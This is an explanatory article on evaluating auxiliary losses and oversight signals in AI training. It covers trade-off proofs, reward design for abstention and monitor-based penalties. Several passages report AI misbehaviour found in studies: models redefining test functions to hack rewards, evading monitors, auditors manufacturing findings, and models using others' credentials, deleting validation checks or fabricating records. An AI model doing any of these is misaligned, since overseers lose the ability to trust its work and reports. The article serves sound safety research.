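# How to judge an extra training or oversight signal when the usual metric is the objective it competes with

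## What an extra signal is and how it is usually judged

An extra signal, in the training of AI models, is any loss, penalty, reward or label that developers add to the objective they would use anyway. They add it to get behavior that the ordinary objective does not reliably produce, such as a chatbot admitting ignorance or a coding model solving a problem instead of tampering with its tests. Developers cannot easily tell whether the signal has had that effect, because the score on the ordinary objective mainly shows how much the signal hurt performance there, and the signal's own value shows only that training changed it as intended.

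### Losses, rewards and held-out data

Training changes a model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve a single figure. If the figure is a loss, lower is better. Most of a language model's training uses next-token loss. The model assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Researchers often convert the average loss into perplexity by taking its exponential. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

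Reinforcement learning usually comes later. The model writes answers, a program or a second model grades each one with a reward, and training makes higher-reward answers more frequent. The *main objective* is the loss or reward the developers would use even without an extra signal.

A large model can lower its training loss by memorising the training examples, so developers test it on *held-out data*, which are examples kept out of training. A model that does well on these has learned something that carries over to new examples.

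### The combined objective

The usual way to add a signal is to sum two terms:

L = L_main + λ · L_extra

L_main is the main objective, L_extra is the extra signal, and the *weight* λ sets how strongly the second counts beside the first. With rewards the sum has the same form, except that training maximises it and a penalty enters with a minus sign. Hsieh, Thornton and colleagues (2024), in *Careful with that Scalpel*, describe the sum as arguably the simplest way to control the trade-off. At λ = 0 the model trains on the main objective alone, and a larger λ usually lowers L_extra at the expense of L_main. (If training reached the exact minimum of the sum, a larger λ could never improve L_main on the training data, as a short proof shows.)

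The most common kind of extra signal is an *auxiliary loss*, a second loss that the developers compute alongside the first. An *oversight signal* comes from checking the model, such as a monitor's flag, a lie detector's score, or a grade on the model's confession of what it did wrong. Some developers train on an oversight signal alone. In *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026), a monitor reads a model's reasoning and predicts whether the answer will show a given behaviour. The reward is +4 when the monitor correctly predicts the behaviour, 0 when it correctly predicts the behaviour's absence, and −2 when it is wrong. The reward has no term for general task accuracy, and the paper acknowledges that nothing in the set-up guarantees it.

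Adding a signal can worsen the main objective, and the amount can depend heavily on the weight λ and the measure chosen. Training the model several times with different values of λ traces a *frontier*, the best value of one measure attainable at each value of another. *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) varied the weight of an auxiliary loss for one model that handled mathematics, code and search tasks. At λ = 1.0, the model scored 72.1 and 65.8 on two mathematics measures and 48.8 on code. At λ = 0.01, the mathematics scores fell to 63.3 and 61.7, while code rose to 57.3. Averaging the scores would hide most of these changes.

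Developers add auxiliary losses for two different reasons, which call for different tests. *AANG* (Dery, Michel and colleagues, 2022) defines auxiliary learning as training on alternative objectives to improve performance on a primary end-task. Under that definition, the end-task score is the right test. Weight decay, a small penalty on the size of the parameters, fits this definition. Hsieh and colleagues observe that practitioners use it because it improves results on new data and rarely care how large the parameters end up. But they also describe auxiliary losses that measure something desirable in itself, such as robustness, for which a developer might knowingly accept a worse main loss. The main loss alone is not a fair test of these, because it doesn't measure the property they were added to improve.

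### Three examples

A language model's main body, its trunk, turns the text so far into an internal representation, and an output head uses that representation to predict the next token. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) added heads that predict later tokens and trained the model on all the heads' losses together. The extra heads can speed up generation, but if a developer discards them after training, any benefit must lie in the trunk. Gloeckle and colleagues measured this benefit mainly by the share of programming problems the models solved. For models trained on ordinary prose, they added tests of summarising and mathematics because they doubted that multiple-choice and likelihood-based tests could show how well a model generates text.

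A reward for admitting uncertainty changes how answers are graded. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. If the model has probability p of being right, the expected reward for answering is p − λ(1 − p), which exceeds zero only when p > λ/(1 + λ). The paper suggests λ = 1 for homework help, which sets this threshold at 50%, and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, which sets it at about 99%. Setting λ to 0 restores the ordinary reward, under which the model always answers.

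The third example uses a monitor, a system that inspects a model's output or internal activity and flags what looks like misconduct. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) rewarded a model for writing code that passed unit tests. A flaw in the environment let the model redefine the function that ran the tests and collect the reward without solving the problem. Exploiting a flaw like this is called reward hacking. In the simplest intervention, the model lost reward whenever the monitor flagged its answer. Wong and colleagues then measured performance with the flaw fixed, so that only real solutions counted.

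| Extra signal | Main objective | Intended benefit | Metric usually reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss for predicting several future tokens | Next-token loss | Better code and reasoning; faster generation | Next-token loss or perplexity on held-out text |
| Reward for admitting uncertainty | Reward for right answers | Fewer confident falsehoods | Accuracy |
| Penalty when a monitor fires | Reward for passing tests | Real solutions in place of reward hacks | Test pass rate, or how often the monitor still fires |

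### How a signal competes with the main objective

Some extra signals do not compete with the main objective. *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) trained a detector of machine-written text with an auxiliary loss for identifying the text's source. The detector's accuracy rose from 96.25% to 97.22% as the weight on that loss, λ, rose from 0 to 1. When a signal does compete with the main objective, the main objective measured on held-out data becomes a *competing metric*, and a drop in it can have three different causes.

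**Shared parameters.** Both losses act on the same numbers, and the change that suits one may harm the other. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which it rises fastest, and a training step moves the parameters a short distance η the opposite way. Write g_main and g_extra for the gradients of the two losses. To first order, a plain gradient step on the combined objective changes the main loss by

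−η (‖g_main‖² + λ ⟨g_main, g_extra⟩).

When the two gradients conflict, their inner product ⟨g_main, g_extra⟩ is negative. The extra term then cancels part of the progress on the main loss, and a large enough λ makes the main loss go up. The gradient of a single auxiliary loss can have both helpful and harmful components. In *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, Teoh (2026) split the multi-token gradient exactly into two components and found that moving the trunk's output along one lowered next-token loss, while moving it along the other raised it.

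Model capacity can also be scarce. Gloeckle and colleagues removed one layer from the trunk for every layer they added as a prediction head, so that they could compare models of equal size. How many parameters the main and auxiliary losses share is a design choice. In *ECHO*, Zhou, Shang and colleagues (2026) make the model's own final layer predict every future token, so the auxiliary loss, weighted at 0.3, directly trains parameters that also predict the next token.

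**Rival behaviours.** A model gives one answer at a time, so a reward that makes one behaviour more frequent makes others rarer. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples a group of answers to the same prompt and reinforces those whose reward exceeds the group's average. Suppose a model responds to a hard question eight times, saying "I don't know" four times and attempting an answer four times, once correctly. If the correct answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, the group's average is 0.125 and the attempts average 0.25, so training favours attempting. If "I don't know" earns 0.5 instead, the group's average rises to 0.375 and training discourages attempts, even though one in four is still correct.

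Because of this competition, the model no longer gives some right answers. *TruthRL* (2025) tried rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5 for abstaining. The negative reward increased hallucination, the positive one produced too much abstention, and the neutral one gave the best balance. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes the abstention reward as a direct control over the trade-off between accuracy and hallucination.

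**The metric's scoring can mark the wanted behaviour wrong.** *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares a model that signals uncertainty correctly with a similar one that guesses whenever it is unsure. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so the guessing model wins. If both models know the answers to 70 questions out of 100 and one in five guesses on the rest is right, the guesser scores 76% and makes 24 false statements, while the other model scores 70% and makes none.

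The remedy depends on the cause. More capacity or a cleaner gradient may ease a conflict over parameters, and a different reward may ease a conflict between behaviours. None of these changes fixes a metric that gives no credit for the behaviour the developers wanted. A six-point fall in accuracy is not enough to tell which of these problems caused it.

### Held-out data and independent measures

Scoring a model on held-out data can reveal that it has memorised its training examples, but not that the metric itself is flawed. If a model was trained to reduce next-token loss, measuring that loss on unseen text still judges the model by its training objective.

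In the monitor example, the developers care about whether the code cheats, and the monitor's verdict is a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for that property. When they use the verdict to measure whether the penalty worked, it becomes the signal's *own score*. Wong and colleagues found that models can learn, during training, to respond in ways that lower the monitor's accuracy. This habit need not be tied to particular programming problems, so the monitor may flag just as few responses on a fresh set, and the low flag rate would look like good behaviour that generalises.

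An *independent measure* is a test, for the intended benefit or a feared harm, that the developers did not use to train or select the model. For the coding model, it could be the pass rate with the flaw fixed or a direct check for overwritten tests, as long as neither was used in training or selection. Developers should also run the measure on held-out data, because memorised examples can distort any score.

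A developer can easily break the condition about selection without noticing. If they train twenty versions and keep the one with the best benchmark score, that score is partly luck, and the benchmark is no longer an independent check on the version they kept. In one small experiment on children's stories, Gloeckle and colleagues reported using the test metric to decide when to stop training. Both methods being compared could benefit from this choice, which limits the damage to the comparison, but the absolute scores are still inflated. Independence is also a matter of degree because an independent measure is usually a proxy too. A coding benchmark, for example, is a proxy for usefulness to programmers and may measure it badly.

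### The two opposite mistakes

A developer who relies on the competing metric risks rejecting a useful signal. In Teoh's experiments, standard multi-token training gave worse next-token perplexity than ordinary training at all four model sizes. At 1.2 billion parameters, perplexity rose from 10.57 to 10.89, an increase of about 0.03 in the underlying loss. Yet after further training on code, the multi-token model of that size beat the ordinary one on both coding benchmarks, by roughly half a point to three points. These gains are modest, and each score is the best over ten sampling settings. On one of two mathematics tests, the multi-token model scored lower, at 23.2 against 24.8. These results leave open whether the auxiliary loss was worth having, but a developer who looked only at perplexity would have rejected it before running the coding tests.

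The opposite mistake is to accept a useless or harmful signal because its own score improved. Weight decay, for example, penalizes the size of the parameters, so it tends to shrink them whether or not the model gets better at anything.

Bottman and Oblomkov give an example of harm. They trained two code models to judge whether programs were correct, with one reward for the verdict "correct", which no test can fully confirm, and a larger one for the verdict "buggy" when the model backed it with an input that exposed the bug. They measured honesty as the share of buggy programs that the model called buggy. As they point out, a model that called every program buggy would score as perfectly honest. When the expected reward for reporting a bug was three times the reward for "correct", the two models called correct programs correct only 45% and 52% of the time. When it was twice the reward, they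 judged correct programs about as well as before training. The honesty measure could not show this difference because it excluded correct programs.

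## What the main objective's own metric can and cannot show

If training finds the exact minimum of the combined objective, adding an extra signal never improves the main loss. Developers can therefore predict, before running the usual test, that the model without the signal will score at least as well as any model with it. The signal can improve the main metric only when training falls short of that minimum, as it does when data are scarce or the main objective is hard to optimise.

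### Why a larger weight cannot help the main loss

Take two weights, λ₁ < λ₂, neither of them negative. Training with λ₁ gives a model with main loss M₁ and extra loss E₁, and training with λ₂ gives a model with M₂ and E₂. Each model minimises its own combined objective, so the other model cannot beat it there:

M₁ + λ₁E₁ ≤ M₂ + λ₁E₂

M₂ + λ₂E₂ ≤ M₁ + λ₂E₁

When we add the two lines, the main losses cancel, and the rest rearranges to

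(λ₂ − λ₁)(E₂ − E₁) ≤ 0.

The first bracket is positive, so E₂ ≤ E₁ and the larger weight never worsens the extra loss. The first inequality then gives M₁ ≤ M₂ + λ₁(E₂ − E₁) ≤ M₂, so the larger weight never improves the main loss.

*Penalty Methods* (Venkatraman and Lakshmanan, 2013) proves both halves of this textbook result for problems where a penalty replaces a constraint. It also shows that if the functions are continuous and the weight λ grows without bound, any limit the minimisers approach satisfies the constraint exactly. A developer can therefore get a nearly perfect score on the constraint by raising λ, whether or not the constraint was worth imposing.

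The proof does not depend on the shape of the losses, so it also covers the irregular, non-convex losses of neural networks. *Trade-off Invariance Principle for minimizers of regularized functionals* (Fornasier, Klemenc and Scagliotti, 2024) states the result about the extra loss for any set of candidates, without assuming any further structure. It also proves that, for all but countably many weights, all exact minimisers at the same weight have the same extra loss, and therefore the same main loss. Two such models could differ in their parameters and behaviour and still have identical scores on both losses.

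The two inequalities also limit the price. Rearranged, they give

λ₁(E₁ − E₂) ≤ M₂ − M₁ ≤ λ₂(E₁ − E₂).

Each unit of improvement in the extra loss raises the main loss by between λ₁ and λ₂ units. Because the developers chose both weights, this ratio reflects their choice and does not show whether the improvement was worth having.

The proof rests on three assumptions:

- Training reaches the exact minimum of the combined objective.
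- Every run searches the same set of models, with the same two losses. Gloeckle and colleagues changed the set when they removed a trunk layer for each added head, whereas a loss on the model's own final layer, as in ECHO, need not change it. Retraining a monitor partway through would change the extra loss.
- Developers measure the losses on the same distribution that training minimised.

An extra signal can change the model without raising the main loss. Hsieh and colleagues point out that large networks have many solutions with the same lowest training loss, and that these can behave very differently on new data. They argue that training should ideally pick the one with the smallest auxiliary loss, which corresponds to letting λ shrink towards zero. The main loss is then the same with and without the signal, so it can't be used to choose between the two models.

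### An example with one parameter

Suppose a model has a single parameter θ, with L_main = θ² and L_extra = (θ − 1)². The main objective pulls θ towards 0 and the extra signal pulls it towards 1. The derivative of the combined objective, L_main + λL_extra, is 2θ + 2λ(θ − 1), which equals zero at θ = λ/(1 + λ).

Suppose also that the developers want θ to be close to a value m that appears in neither loss. Their true loss is (θ − m)². The table compares the cases m = 0.3 and m = −0.2.

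| λ | θ | L_main | L_extra | True loss if m = 0.3 | True loss if m = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.090 | 0.040 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.826 | 0.044 | 0.085 |
| 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.49 |
| 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

If m = 0.3, θ moves towards the right value as the signal's weight λ increases, reaches it at about λ = 0.43, and then overshoots. At λ = 1.5, θ is as far from 0.3 as it was without the signal, so the signal helps at every positive weight below 1.5 and harms above it. If m = −0.2, the signal harms at every positive weight because it moves θ further from the right value.

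The columns for L_main and L_extra are the same in both worlds because neither formula contains m. More runs would make these measurements more precise, but the developers still couldn't tell from them which world they were in. Judging the signal by L_main alone amounts to assuming that m = 0, and using L_extra alone amounts to assuming that m = 1.

A small increase in the main loss can also accompany a large change in the true loss. At λ = 0.1 the main loss rises by only 0.008, yet the true loss halves in one world and doubles in the other. The main loss is flat near its minimum, so a small movement in θ raises it in proportion to the square of the movement, while the true loss changes roughly in proportion to the movement itself.

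### Limited data

The third assumption can fail when data are scarce. A model that memorises its training data can have a training loss far below its held-out loss. An extra signal that makes memorising harder may then raise the training loss but lower the held-out loss, which is the one developers usually report.

In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this situation. They trained a language model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens of web text, about one fortieth of what a standard scaling rule recommends for that size, and repeated the text for 100 passes or more. With ordinary training, the held-out loss reached its minimum of 4.015 on pass 16 and rose from then on.

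Chen and colleagues' extra signals were augmentations, which alter the training examples but not the loss formula. The share of altered examples still works much like the weight λ. If half the texts run backwards, for instance, training minimises an equal mix of the forward and backward prediction losses, as it would with λ = 1. They always tested the models on ordinary next-token prediction.

| Change to the training examples | Lowest held-out loss | Pass |
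|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Replace 15% of input tokens at random | 3.841 | 28 |
| Reverse half the texts | 3.910 | 32 |
| Predict one to five tokens ahead, usually the next | 3.870 | 60 |
| Predict one to five tokens ahead, each equally often | 4.016 | 32 |
| Replace 15% at random and predict ahead, usually the next | 3.995 | 44 |
| Replace 5% at random, reverse half, and predict ahead, usually the next | 3.805 | 68 |

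The gains depended heavily on the setup. Predicting ahead helped when about 64% of the samples still had the next token as their target, but the gain disappeared when that share fell to 20%. Random replacement and predicting ahead each worked well alone, but their gains nearly cancelled when the two were combined. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the random tokens corrupting the context needed to predict further ahead. Lowering the learning rate at the end of training improved the combination to 3.909, still worse than either method alone.

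The best combination lowered held-out loss by 0.21, a large improvement, but the evidence from other tasks is weaker. Chen and colleagues tested the ordinary model and seven augmented models on five benchmarks. All the augmented models had a higher mean accuracy than the ordinary model's 41.0%, by between 0.2 and 2.3 points. The model with the lowest loss came second in accuracy, at 42.9%. The most accurate model, at 43.3%, had only the fourth-lowest loss, and 2.0 points of its 2.3-point gain came from COPA, a benchmark of causal reasoning. On PIQA, a benchmark about everyday physical situations, six of the seven augmented models did worse than the ordinary one. Chen and colleagues call individual scores at this model size noisy and treat them only as corroboration.

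### Hard optimisation

Even with unlimited data, training may stop far from the minimum. This is common in reinforcement learning, where a model may try many actions before it earns any reward. An extra signal can then help the model learn something that it would learn only slowly from the main objective.

In an early study of this effect, *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity*, Du, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) compared the gradients of the main and auxiliary losses using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Their simplest example has a main loss of (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss of θ². At θ = −20, both losses fall as θ increases, so the auxiliary loss speeds up training. At θ = 5, the main loss falls as θ increases but the auxiliary loss rises, so the auxiliary loss hinders training.

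Du and colleagues proposed using the auxiliary gradient only when its cosine similarity with the main gradient is not negative. They proved that, with small enough steps, training under this rule still converges to a local minimum of the main loss. The proof doesn't guarantee faster convergence, and they give examples in which the rule slows training.

Researchers tested the cosine rule on agents that moved around a 15 × 15 grid to find rewards worth 5 or 10 points. They first trained a teacher, then removed the 10-point rewards and trained a new agent with an auxiliary loss for imitating the teacher. Imitation still helped the agent find the smaller rewards, but it also drew the agent to places where the 10-point rewards had been. After 10,000 steps, an agent without the auxiliary loss averaged slightly more than 1 point. Adding the loss at a constant weight made learning faster at first,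 but the score levelled off at about 1 point. With the cosine rule, the agent averaged 3 points.

A developer who compared only the first two final scores would have concluded that imitation was useless, when it helped in some situations and hurt in others. But the cosine rule did worse than simply adding the losses when Du and colleagues used a teacher that was perfect for the new task, because noise in the gradients hid their agreement.

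Hsieh and colleagues handled this noise differently. They average the main gradient over recent steps, remove the part of the auxiliary gradient that lies along this average, and update the model using what remains together with the current main gradient. If the average is accurate, the auxiliary loss has no first-order effect on the main loss. In their experiments, this gave a better frontier than the weighted sum. Some of the harm to the main objective that developers measure may therefore come from how they combined the two losses, and a better training method could reduce it.

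Gradient similarity is a poor way to judge a signal that developers value for its own sake. Du and colleagues assumed that only the main task mattered, so they could reasonably ignore an auxiliary loss whenever its gradient conflicted with the main task's. In the one-parameter example, the gradients conflict everywhere between θ = 0 and θ = 1. If m = 0.3, the whole benefit lies in that range, and a developer who followed the cosine rule would finish at θ = 0 with none of it. Gradient similarity also captures only the immediate effect of a step. As Du and colleagues acknowledge, a step that raises the main loss now might produce internal representations that lower it later.

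If the comparison was fair and the difference is larger than the noise, a gain on the main metric shows that the signal helped the model cope with limited data or difficult optimisation. A loss shows how much the signal worsened the main metric, but not whether the signal is worth having, because useful and harmful signals can both cause a loss. However, if the signal's only purpose was to improve the main metric, a loss is a good reason to drop it.

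### Two losses that did not help depth routing

Lin (2026) tested two losses of this kind in *Revisiting Auxiliary Losses for Conditional Depth Routing*. In an ordinary language model, every layer passes every token through a full feed-forward network, which is a large block of computation. Depth routing saves computation by sending some tokens through a much smaller block instead. A small network called a gate scores each token, and the highest-scoring tokens go through the full network.

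Lin used a 12-layer model with 157.5 million parameters and put gates in the last four layers. Each gate sent half the tokens down the full path and the rest down a low-compute path, which used about 3% as much compute. Lin started from a pretrained model, froze most of it, and trained only the gates and the low-compute paths, which have about 0.83 to 0.85 million parameters. Each main configuration ran for 20,000 steps with three random seeds.

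The next-token loss gives the gate a weak and noisy training signal because its gradient must pass back through several layers. Lin therefore added labels from an "oracle", a procedure that estimates how much a token gains from full computation. At one layer, the oracle runs the token through both the full path and the lower-compute path. It then uses the full path for everything in all later layers and compares the prediction losses over a window of eight tokens. If the lower-compute path gives a higher loss, the full path was worth using. One auxiliary loss (weight 1.0) trained the gate's score to match the difference in loss. The other (weight 0.2) trained the gate to rank pairs of tokens in the same order as the oracle.

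Lin tried these losses with two gates. The simple gate computes a score directly from the token's current representation. The predictive gate first predicts the result of each path, and a further auxiliary loss trains those predictions. For both gates, removing the two oracle-based losses lowered the best held-out next-token loss in all three seeds.

| Measure | Simple gate, with oracle losses | Simple gate, without | Predictive gate, with oracle losses | Predictive gate, without |
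|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest held-out loss | 5.0636 | 5.0589 | 5.0614 | 5.0597 |
| Average held-out loss over training | 5.0747 | 5.0667 | 5.0707 | 5.0678 |
| First step at which loss reached 5.070 | 9,167 | 4,667 | 8,333 | 6,167 |
| Training compute, relative to using only the full path | 1.513 | 1.054 | 1.527 | 1.068 |

The improvements in quality are tiny. Perplexity falls from about 158.2 to 157.4 with the simple gate and from 157.8 to 157.5 with the predictive one. The lowest loss improves by an average of 0.0047 and 0.0018, both less than the 0.005 threshold that Lin had set after pilot runs for differences in final loss. Lin calls the improvement directionally stable but does not claim that it passes the threshold. Three seeds are also few for measuring differences this small.

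The compute savings are much clearer. For the predictive gate, estimated compute fell from about 1.53 to 1.07 times the full-path baseline, and measured training time on one GPU fell from 2.87 to 1.75 hours. The compute needed to run the trained model did not change.

Lin's main explanation is that the oracle's labels are *off-policy*, meaning that they describe choices the gates do not make. The oracle assumes that every later layer uses the full path, which can repair some of the damage from a low-compute step. In the real model, half the tokens in each later gated layer take the low-compute path, so less of the damage gets repaired. The labels therefore tend to understate the damage from choosing the low-compute path, and the mismatch may grow as the gates learn.

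This explanation is plausible, but it requires the labels to have been too low by more for some tokens than for others, and Lin did not measure whether they were. If the error were the same for every token, the order of the tokens would stay the same, and so would the routing. Lin also lists other possible causes, including a weight that was too high, a direct conflict between the gradients, and a loss that trains the exact size of the scores when only their order affects the routing.

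The experiments also show that an extra signal's value can depend on which others are present. With the oracle losses, the predictive gate learned faster than the simple gate and reached a slightly lower loss. Without them, the simple gate was ahead in every seed, by 0.0004 to 0.0012, which Lin treats as no detectable difference. Lin suggests that the predictive gate's own auxiliary loss may have helped mainly by offsetting the harm from the oracle losses, but has not tested this separately.

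The next-token loss also did not show a difference in the gates' scores. Lin converted each score into a probability of using the full path. Without the oracle losses, the predictive gate's average probability stayed near 0.496 in every seed, while the simple gate's was 0.622, 0.372 and 0.370. The routing rule always picks the top half of the scores, so both gates sent half the tokens down the full path. If a developer instead sent every token above a fixed score down the full path, the amount of computation the simple gate used could vary widely between seeds. These averages do not show how closely individual scores matched the benefit of full computation, which is what the larger oracle loss was meant to train.

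Lin describes the two oracle losses as "net-negative", which fairly describes their combined effect on next-token loss and training overhead for this model, with these loss weights and labels. Lin added them to help the gates reach a lower next-token loss, so the result is a good reason to leave them out of this recipe. It doesn't establish that oracle labels are harmful in general. Lin did not vary the weights, test the losses separately, or build labels from the gates' actual choices, so a smaller weight or a better label might still help. Lin also did not test later tasks, larger models, or training the whole network. Lin notes that explicit labels might become more useful in deeper models, where the next-token gradient has further to travel before it reaches the gate.

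## Choosing a measure that training does not optimise

Next-token loss was a fair test of Lin's two oracle losses, because Lin added them to reduce it. Most oversight signals have another purpose, so developers have to find a measure of how well the signal serves that purpose. They should choose the measure before training, because a developer who looks through forty benchmark scores afterwards will almost always find one that improved.

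### The benefit and the likeliest harm

A developer can begin by writing one sentence on what the signal should improve and another on the damage it is most likely to do. "The model will be more honest" is too vague to test. If the signal rewards the model for admitting uncertainty, the benefit is fewer confident falsehoods, and the most likely harm is that the model stops answering questions it would have got right, both of which the developer can count. If the signal penalises the model whenever a monitor flags it, the benefit is more real solutions, and the most likely harm is cheating that the monitor no longer catches.

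The benefit and the harm usually need separate measures. Bottman and Oblomkov's honesty score, for example, could not measure the models' errors on correct programs.

Harms are harder to name than benefits because the developer has to guess how training might go wrong, but past failures are a good source. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes fixed tests for failures such as bypassing an explicit denial, hiding an obstacle from the user, and carrying out unauthorised requests from other AI agents. These tests cover only failures that somebody has already noticed, so OpenAI also runs "auditor" agents, which alter tasks and environments to find new kinds of misbehaviour. They have caught models using other people's credentials, removing validation checks that blocked progress, and fabricating replacement records without telling the user. A developer could run the same search on two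 models, one trained with the extra signal and one without, and compare the misbehaviour it finds.

### Four tests for a measure

A good measure of the benefit or the harm passes four tests:

- Training did not optimise it, either directly or through a close substitute.
- The developers did not use it to choose λ, or to choose a checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training).
- It fails for different reasons than the signal does.
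- It is sensitive enough to register the effect the developers expect.

It is easy to overlook that a measure is a close substitute for the training objective. If one language model grades answers during training and another from the same family grades them afterwards, the two will probably give high scores to the same kinds of answer. Pretraining can also contaminate a measure. Web text includes plenty of discussion of how a well-behaved AI would answer a question about its own goals, so a model may have learned the expected reply without being rewarded for it.

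Luck can considerably inflate the best score among twenty versions. If each version can answer 70% of questions like those in a 500-question test, chance gives each score a standard error of about two points. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best score will be nearly four points too high on average. Testing the chosen version on 500 new questions removes that inflation, but doesn't correct a flaw in the measure. If the grader favours long answers, the developer will tend to choose the value of λ that produces the longest answers, and the grader will favour them again on the new questions. It is therefore safest to choose λ with one measure and judge the result with another.

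The third test matters because two checks can fail on the same models. Suppose a signal and a measure each miss 20% of unsound models. If their misses are independent, 4% of unsound models get past both, but if they miss the same models, 20% do and the measure adds nothing. To look for shared failures, developers can train a model against one detector, find the misbehaviour that remains, and test whether the other detectors have become worse at catching it.

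An independent measure can still be too insensitive. If a model cheats on one task in a thousand, a test of 500 tasks has a 39% chance of including at least one instance of cheating, and the developer would need about 3,000 tasks to raise the chance to 95%. A benchmark on which every model scores 99% is also insensitive, because it leaves little room to show improvement. Developers can check sensitivity by building a model known to have the fault, for instance by training it in, and seeing whether the measure detects it.

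### What different measures reveal and miss

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Later tasks, such as solving programming problems after pretraining | Whether the signal improved something people use the model for | Harms outside the chosen tasks; errors in the tasks' answer keys |
| Performance after further fine-tuning | Useful internal representations that the model does not yet put to use | Harms in the model as it stands; differences that the extra training erases |
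| Step-by-step checking of reasoning | Right answers reached by invalid steps | Computation that the written steps leave out |
| Calibration | Whether answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time | Whether the model knows much |
| Outside judges | Problems that developers overlook or would prefer not to find | Anything the judges have no access to |
| Planted ground truth | How often a method finds a fault that is certainly there | Natural faults that differ from the planted ones |
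| Causal interventions | Whether an internal feature really drives a behaviour | Other routes to the same behaviour; side effects of the intervention |
| Time-limited human review | Whether people can catch errors in the time they would really have | Errors that take longer to find; wrong answers that persuade |

Calibration needs to be paired with a measure of whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. A reward for calibration could produce a model that gives every answer 70% confidence and gets 70% of them right. That model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone tell which answers are right.

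Causal interventions help test whether a pattern of activity inside a model causes a behaviour, which merely seeing them together cannot establish. Researchers may find a pattern that appears whenever a model behaves well under observation. They can then remove the pattern and run the same tasks again. If the behaviour stays the same, either the pattern did not cause it or the model has another way to produce it.

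Planted ground truth means hiding a known behaviour in a model and checking whether a method can find it. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, used planted behaviours to train an auditor, a language model that questions other models to look for concerning conduct. They wrote the hidden behaviour into the target model's system prompt, the instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, so they always knew the right answer. They first tried two rewards that scored each investigation separately: a rating of how concerning the auditor's findings were, and a pass-or-fail reward on targets with planted behaviours. The auditors learned to exploit both by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions they had not established.

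Knowing the right answer therefore did not make the reward safe to optimise. Rosu and Wang got better results when a judge compared two investigations of the same target, but they still had to mix in harmless targets, with nothing to find, to keep false alarms low. In the best configuration, these made up half of the training. A small model, Haiku 4.5, then scored 99.6 on avoiding false alarms and 72.7 for audit quality, against 68.0 for the much larger Opus 4.6. The realism of its investigations rose from 4.6 to 14.0, which is useful evidence because realism had no reward of its own. The trained auditor also did well on targets whose hidden behaviours came from fine-tuning instead of a prompt, which partly answers the worry that prompted behaviours are unusually easy to find.

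Outside judges can also help because developers choose what to measure and have reasons to want a good result. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers must be able to make about whether their models try to subvert the people who train and control them. The claims are that training did not reward subversion, strong evaluations found no tendency towards it, the model never attempted it in internal use, and monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it. An outsider who sees only the finished model can partly test the second claim, but testing the others requires access to training data, internal logs and monitoring systems.

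Access of this kind comes with conditions. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the terms of agreements that OpenAI signed in November 2026 with four outside assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire). OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the arrangement but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged in September. Even an institutionally independent assessor may not provide an independent measure, because if it studies only the transcripts that the developer's monitor flagged, it will miss everything the monitor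 missed.

Any test of behaviour also has the weakness that a model may recognise it as a test. OpenAI compared models' behaviour in evaluations and in real use, and found that models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the reverse of what it had expected. The models that scored better in the evaluation still tended to do better in real use. This is moderately good news for judging an extra signal, because the developer only needs to compare two models. But the comparison fails if the signal itself makes a model better at recognising tests, so the developer should measure that too.

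### When a stand-in can replace the real outcome

Medical researchers have a similar problem when a trial measures something quick, such as blood pressure, in place of something slow, such as death. They call the quick measure a *surrogate endpoint*. In *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (1989), the biostatistician Ross Prentice required that a valid test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. Write Z for the treatment, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome. Prentice's central condition is

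P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The condition means that once we know a patient's surrogate value, knowing which treatment they received does not help us predict the outcome any better. It fails if the treatment also affects the outcome without changing the surrogate, for example through a side effect. The surrogate must also predict the outcome.

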